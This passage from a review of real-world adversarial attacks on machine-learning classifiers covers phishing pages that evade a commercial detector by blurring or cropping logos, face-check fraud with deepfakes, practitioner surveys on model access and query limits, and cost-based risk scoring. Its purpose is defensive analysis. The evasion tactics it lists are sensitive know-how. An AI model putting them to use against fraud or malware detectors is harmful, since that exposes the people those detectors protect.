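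The contest is weaker evidence that experts prefer manual methods. The winners had planned to copy the detectors through queries and build the attack on the copies, but changed their minds when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred queries. They also waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate how long they worked. If the contest had not ranked teams by number of queries, the fourth team's approach might have been the sensible one, since it probably took little human effort.

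The table classifies the tests by the three axes. Cylance, Proofpoint and the contest detectors label each input as either harmful or harmless, so targeted and untargeted attacks on them are the same.

| Test | Knowledge | Goal | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's file-type model before the fix | White-box | Any wrong file type | Individual |
| The same model after the fix | Gray-box: design and similar data, but no parameters or key | Any wrong file type | Individual |
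| Cylance | White-box, according to Raff and colleagues | "Harmless" | Universal |
| Proofpoint | Gray-box: information in processed e-mails | "Harmless" | Either, once the attacker has a surrogate |
| Phishing contest | Black-box with scores | "Harmless" | Individual |

Nasr and colleagues call the attacker in the second row black-box, although the attacker knows the architecture, the training code and the algorithm of the defence.

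### What phishers changed

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples made by criminals. A security company gave them the records of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to identify web pages that imitate known brands. The detector sends pages it cannot classify with confidence to human analysts.

Accounts of this study give different figures. According to the paper, in July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated, or might have imitated, the 40 most targeted domains, and it flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these and stopped when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The slides that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023 round the number flagged to "9K". The NIST taxonomy gives the number flagged as 4,600, which is the number reviewed. It also says that the researchers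 identified 100 adversarial examples, but the paper calls them only possible ones.

The 100 pages are about 2% of those reviewed. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo. The detector failed on these pages, but not necessarily because someone attacked it.

The table shows what the phishers had done. Many pages combined several tactics, so the counts add up to more than 100.

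| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Masking was the rarest tactic in the study, although summaries usually mention it alongside cropping and blurring. Attackers can make all of these changes without a gradient, a surrogate or queries. Phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. Queries would also be slow, because an attacker who wants to learn the detector's decision has to subscribe to the company's product, open the phishing page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

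The study can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, partly because the researchers looked at pages queued for analysts. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe how a commercial detector of this type treats a page as phishing if its confidence is high, treats it as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends only the pages in between to analysts. An attacker who could optimise against the detector would aim for a low score, in line with Biggio and Roli's argument that real attackers want confident errors. Such a page would pass as harmless and never enter the queue, so a search of the queue tends to find attempts that only partly worked.

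A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector, and norms don't capture that limit. Draganovic and colleagues showed people pages that had got past a commercial detector's stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most of the 126 participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as suspicious. Blurring a logo may therefore help a page evade the detector but make the victim suspicious. A phisher's perturbation budget is whatever the victim will overlook, which can be far more than 8/255 per pixel.

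### Several layers of defence

A successful phishing page or spam post usually has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook used against spam:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts. It blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether an account is fake or stolen.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as posting unusually fast.
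4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a neural network that detects nudity.

Most research papers study attacks on a model like the content model in the fourth layer. If each layer independently let through 30% of spam attempts (an invented figure), about 0.8% would get past all four. An attacker with a perfect adversarial example for the content model would raise this only to 2.7%, because the first three layers would still stop the rest.

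Facebook's system also gives attackers poor feedback. A spammer doesn't learn which layer detected the post, and Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human or wait before acting. Sending the same post twice can produce different responses. The label-only attacks in the laboratory experiments assume prompt, consistent answers, which this spammer doesn't get.

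Google's phishing-page detector has a simpler form of the same protection, since a page must get past two classifiers, according to Miao (2023). But extra components don't always add protection. In Gmail, the file-type model decided which scanner examined a file, so one error in that model could make the file miss a later, much stronger check.

### Fraud against face checks

The clearest malicious cases involve face recognition. The NIST taxonomy cites ID.me, a US company that verifies identities online for government agencies. In the second half of 2020, ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes (computer-generated imitations of a person), or pictures and videos of other people. The fraudsters wanted to claim unemployment benefits. The figure covers only attempts that the company noticed, so it is unclear how many succeeded. In a later case, US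 prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Raff and colleagues describe a more costly case in China, where a government tax system used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals stole people's photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues class this as a black-box attack.

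Whether these were adversarial examples depends on how strictly one defines the term. The fraudsters did alter inputs on purpose to get a wrong decision. But a stolen photograph does show the person whose identity is being claimed, so a face-matching model that accepts it has arguably made no mistake. The failure is in the check that a live person is present, which makes the fraud similar to a replay attack on a plant monitor. The fraud is usually targeted, since the fraudster needs to match one particular identity, and it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

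### Disputes over "real-world" cases

Raff and colleagues examined eight well-known cases, most from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and asked what each shows about risk. Three of the cases concern copied models, leaked data or copied search results rather than altered inputs.

| Case | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Cylance | Researchers reported it to the company, and malicious use may never have occurred |
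| Proofpoint | Researchers reported it, and other parts of the filter still worked |
| Copying a translation model | The test covered one language pair, and copying all of them would be harder than building a rival |
| Exposed face-recognition code and data | A badly configured web service caused the leak |
| Printed patch on a hat to avoid recognition | The patch draws attention to the wearer |
| Universal sound that fools a voice check | It seems to need a known room and a fixed distance from the microphone |
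| Chinese tax fraud | Fingerprints or cryptographic keys would have made it much harder |
| Bing copying Google's search results | Neither side needed machine learning |

These objections are not equally strong. If nobody has used an attack maliciously, there is no evidence yet of how often it happens. But an attack is no less real because a better defence exists, and the tax office lost its money whether or not it could have used fingerprints. The objection to the hat depends on someone watching, and an unattended camera might record the patch without anyone reacting.

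Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company, because an attacker with that much access would have easier options. They make exceptions for stolen data and for models that customers can take apart, as with Cylance. The Gmail case adds a third exception, because the model's owner had published its parameters.

The two papers also differ on which method is easiest for someone spreading malware. Raff and colleagues say that cheap, widely available tools for disguising a program's contents can get it past all modern antivirus software, so attackers don't need adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues say the usual ways of disguising malware are laborious and argue that fooling Gmail's file-type model was easier than fooling a specialised scanner. Neither group measured how long an attacker would need for each method. The easiest method probably depends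 on the system, and the Gmail attack was unusually convenient because its target was a small public model.

### Why few incidents are on record

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The search is a weak test because it finds only incidents that someone noticed, reported and described in researchers' terms. The ID.me fraud, for example, could easily appear under "identity theft" instead.

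Investigators also can't easily tell how an attacker made a deceptive input. A blurred logo might be a guess, or the result of an optimisation that favoured blurring. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Their 2023 conference poster is more cautious than the title of their paper. In the poster, they accept that real attackers may compute gradients and call for forensic methods that could show it.

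A plant would have even more trouble recognising such an attack. If an intruder hid a bearing fault with a small perturbation and the machine later broke down, the engineers would see that the monitor had missed a fault, which also happens without an attacker. To tell the difference, they would need a trustworthy copy of the original vibration signal to compare with what the classifier received.

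Poor detection could explain the lack of evidence for hidden attacks, but it doesn't show that they exist. The phishing study gives reason to doubt that they are common. Simple tactics were already getting pages past a commercial detector's stricter threshold, and criminals who can succeed by blurring a logo have little reason to train a surrogate model.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 haven't changed this picture. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still knew of "very few cases" in which real adversaries had used gradients to do specific harm to a production system. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but they were citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search. They consider blind changes the most practical attacks because an attacker can make them without querying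 the model or knowing anything about it. The FBI's 2026 warnings add no case of an attacker fooling a classifier.

The missing frequency matters because it determines whether a defence is worth its cost. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. The error rates are then

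- ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
- robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally serious and training costs nothing, the robust model is better only when z is less than p × A. In the simulated chemical plant, adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy from about 89% to 77%, so z is 0.12. That network would make fewer errors than the undefended one only if more than 13% of all inputs were attacks.

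Errors caused by an attacker may be much more harmful than ordinary ones. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same defence would be worthwhile once a successful attack did about 156 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong diagnosis. If one input in a million were an attack, a successful attack would have to do about 156,000 times as much harm.

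## What practitioners report and what researchers assume

Incident records contain only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems can add what they worry about and how much access their systems give outsiders.

### A low priority in industry

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several studies of practitioners. In 2020, Kumar and others surveyed 28 companies. Most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, and they worried mainly about poisoning. In 2021, many developers told Boenisch and others that they had never thought about securing their models. In a larger survey led by Kathrin Grosse in 2022, the general response to countermeasures was "Why do so?"

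These answers are weak evidence about risk, because people who are unfamiliar with evasion attacks can't judge how likely they are. A 2021 study by Sun and others is more informative because it examined mobile apps instead of asking for opinions. They found that 41% of the apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs such an app may be able to extract the model's parameters, so a lack of concern can make white-box attacks easier.

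Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic reason for the low priority of adversarial examples in a 2022 Twitter discussion. Many other attacks already get past detectors, so he saw no reason to put adversarial examples first. In his view, the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common mark for a defender to block, not in computing a single example. He bet that Sophos would stop most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. His argument is a good one in the case of malware, which criminals send to many victims, but a saboteur who wants to hide a single fault in a plant doesn't need to attack at scale.

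### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports what practitioners said third parties could access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI filled in an anonymous questionnaire, 70 of them only partly. About half had models in production. The table shows the respondents' answers about access.

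| Part of the system | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |

An attack usually needs a combination of these. Of the 203 people who answered all four questions, about 44% let third parties send queries and see outputs but did not give them access to the parameters or training data. About 34% gave no access at all. Another 10% accepted inputs without showing outputs, so an attacker could only change inputs blindly or use a transfer attack.

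White-box evasion requires the model's parameters and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of all participants gave third parties both. A larger share, 34.6%, let third parties submit inputs, with or without the parameters. The survey therefore suggests that black-box research describes what outsiders can do much better than white-box research does.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

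| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range where few systems set their limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. By their figures, an attack that needs 100,000 queries is possible on about 17% of the systems, one that needs 1,000 on 24%, and one that needs 100 on 29%. Cutting the queries a thousandfold less than doubles the number of systems within reach, because many systems allow either unlimited queries or none.

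The comparison also leaves out the attacker's goal and whether the model returns scores or only labels. In the earlier ImageNet experiments, either factor could change the number of queries more than a hundredfold. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask about confidence scores, but their test participants found the question too specific.

The 36.5% in the table is also hard to reconcile with the 48.1% who said that third parties couldn't query the model. The two figures probably come from different questions. The lowest answer for the number of queries in the printed questionnaire is "<10", so some systems listed under "none" may allow a few, and a transfer attack needs only one query.

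More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, far fewer than in an ImageNet picture. With fewer features, small changes to each one have a smaller total effect. In the earlier vibration example, the same change per reading would raise the loss by 0.1 with 100 readings, instead of 2.05 with 2,048. Experiments on large images may therefore exaggerate how vulnerable these systems are to tiny changes, unless each feature has more influence on the output.

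### Who answered, and what they could know

Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online groups, including one for machine-learning security. They report a margin of error of about 6%, calculated as if the sample were random, so it doesn't account for who chose to take part. About 14% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity. Participants could also choose manufacturing as their industry, but the paper gives no separate results for it, so we can't tell from the survey whether plants keep their models more closed than other companies do.

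The 4.1% also depends on the definition of a third party. Grosse and colleagues distinguish third parties from people within a company, including employees and clients. The figure therefore leaves out most insiders, intruders and customers who take a product apart, who are the people most likely to get white-box access to a plant's monitor. The survey measures access that is open to the public, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher.

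Practitioners also can't report attacks they haven't noticed, so a survey of this kind can't show how many went unseen. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale up to 100. The answers centred on 50, with half of them between about 25 and 75, and Grosse and colleagues decided they were too uninformative to analyse. Many participants may have been guessing. Practitioners do notice some attacks, and earlier work led by Grosse recorded their reports of evasion and poisoning.

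### What researchers study

Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Two of the researchers read each paper independently and then compared notes.

Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models, such as decision trees, for data in tables. Images appeared in 63% of the papers, while malware, phishing and intrusion detection together made up 5%. Nearly 80% tested a model without the processing steps that surround it in a real product. About 20% included a system that the reviewers considered deployed, a category that included popular public models such as the object detector YOLO.

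Only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in dollars, and about 27% didn't mention cost in any form. One of the three priced the projectors for an attack that uses light, some at a few hundred dollars. The other two priced their queries at a few dollars. None of the 88 measured the cost of the attacker's own time.

Research was already changing by 2021. The share of papers that measured some kind of drawback, such as the queries needed or the accuracy lost, rose from less than 30% in 2019 to more than 60% in the next two years. The share of papers on images fell from over 75% to 50%. The review leaves out machine-learning conferences, where researchers published many of the standard attacks, so it doesn't represent the whole field.

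The meanings of "white-box" and "gray-box" differ between the papers in the same way as between the two accounts in the NIST taxonomy. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the colour terms and state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and whether "access" means reading the component or changing it.

### Whole systems and human effort

More broadly, they propose describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy for the whole system. An attacker who knows everything about a bearing classifier but nothing about the filter in front of it has only limited knowledge of the monitor. An attack can also succeed without the model making an error. In one of the reviewed papers, the attacker prepared an image that turned into a different one when the system shrank it. The model correctly classified the shrunken image, but the system gave the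 wrong answer for the image the user had sent.

Apruzzese and colleagues also want every threat model to include costs. The designer first compares the attacker's expected benefit with the cost of the attack to estimate how likely the attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would cause to get the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

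Labour can make up most of an attack's cost. Suppose an attack needs $22 worth of queries, as in the earlier estimate for a commercial image service, and three weeks of an expert's time. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, 120 hours of labour would cost $12,000, while halving the number of queries would save $11. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating labour from the time it takes to write the attack's code, for instance by using the dates on which programmers saved each version. They call this method imperfect. It would miss time spent thinking and overstate the cost for a later attacker who can reuse the code.

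The attacker's gain and the defender's loss can also differ. If ransomware gets past a detector and the victim pays the ransom, the attacker gains that money, but the company that made the detector may lose almost nothing. A supplier of bearing monitors that isn't liable for breakdowns could likewise lose little, so it would have little financial reason to pay for a defence, even if the plant would benefit.

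### The case for assuming a strong attacker

A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues objected that testing only against weak attackers can be misleading. Some defences withstand any attacker who can only send queries, which the reviewer considered a reasonable aim. Others work only until the attacker finds out what the defender is doing. A filter that a plant secretly applies to its vibration signal could be such a defence. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

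Apruzzese and colleagues agree that a defence that works against an all-knowing attacker is better, but they object to rejecting a paper just because its attacker knows less, when that attacker is the more likely threat. elShehaby and Matrawy go further, saying that most defences against gradient attacks in network intrusion detection take a lot of resources and bring little benefit. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds it unclear how the standard research threat model applies to deployed systems.

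Much of this disagreement comes from using one test for two purposes. A worst-case test is the right way to find out whether a model has a weakness, but it can't show whether a plant should spend its budget on adversarial training or on a second sensor. Raff and colleagues therefore call for separate benchmarks for realistic threats, alongside the laboratory ones.

Cost estimates can also go out of date quickly. The language-model agents tested in 2025 often failed, but for a few dollars per attempt they replaced some of the expert labour that made such attacks expensive in 2022. Predictions of widespread attacks have been unreliable too. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, and nothing in the incident records suggests that this happened.

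### From attack settings to a risk score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) turns such judgements into a number for each type of attack on a given system. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. The answers rate each condition for an attack from 0 to 1, including how easily the attacker can alter inputs and how much of the output they see. A program multiplies the ratings that matter for an attack to get its feasibility, then rescales the result. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks.

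For each of the two, the likelihood of the attack is its feasibility multiplied by the average success rate in similar published experiments. The final score is

risk = 10 × impact × [1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)].

The impact also runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number and severity of the possible harms. In an invented example, a label-only attack on a bearing monitor has a digital feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 90%, so its likelihood is 0.54. Shaking the machine has a feasibility of 0.2 and a success rate of 30%, so its likelihood is 0.06. The term in brackets is then 1 − 0.46 × 0.94, or about 0.57. With an impact of 0.8, the risk score is about 4.5.

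Another rule sets the score to zero if the attack is impossible in the given setting. For example, white-box and score-based attacks both get zero if the attacker sees only the model's decisions.

The scores are better for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing systems. As Shapira and colleagues describe the rescaling, the most feasible attack on a system always gets a feasibility of 1, however difficult that attack is. If a plant made every attack ten times less feasible, its scores would hardly change.

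The success rates come from academic papers, 56% of them on computer vision, so the figures for a bearing monitor would often come from loosely related experiments. A language model extracted the data, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

Shapira and colleagues tested the method on six systems, including an email malware classifier and a model that ranks product reviews, but no industrial monitor. Three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They had seen the results before rating them, and nobody compared the scores with actual attacks, so the test measures only whether experts find the rankings plausible. The experts also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring could reveal one that needs many.

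The method can also estimate the benefit of a defence by multiplying the old score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training. For the review-ranking model, a success rate of 30% lowered the top score from 5.98 to 1.80. But the old score already includes a success rate, so this formula exaggerates the benefit. If an attack succeeded half the time both before and after training, the score would fall by half even though the defence had achieved nothing.
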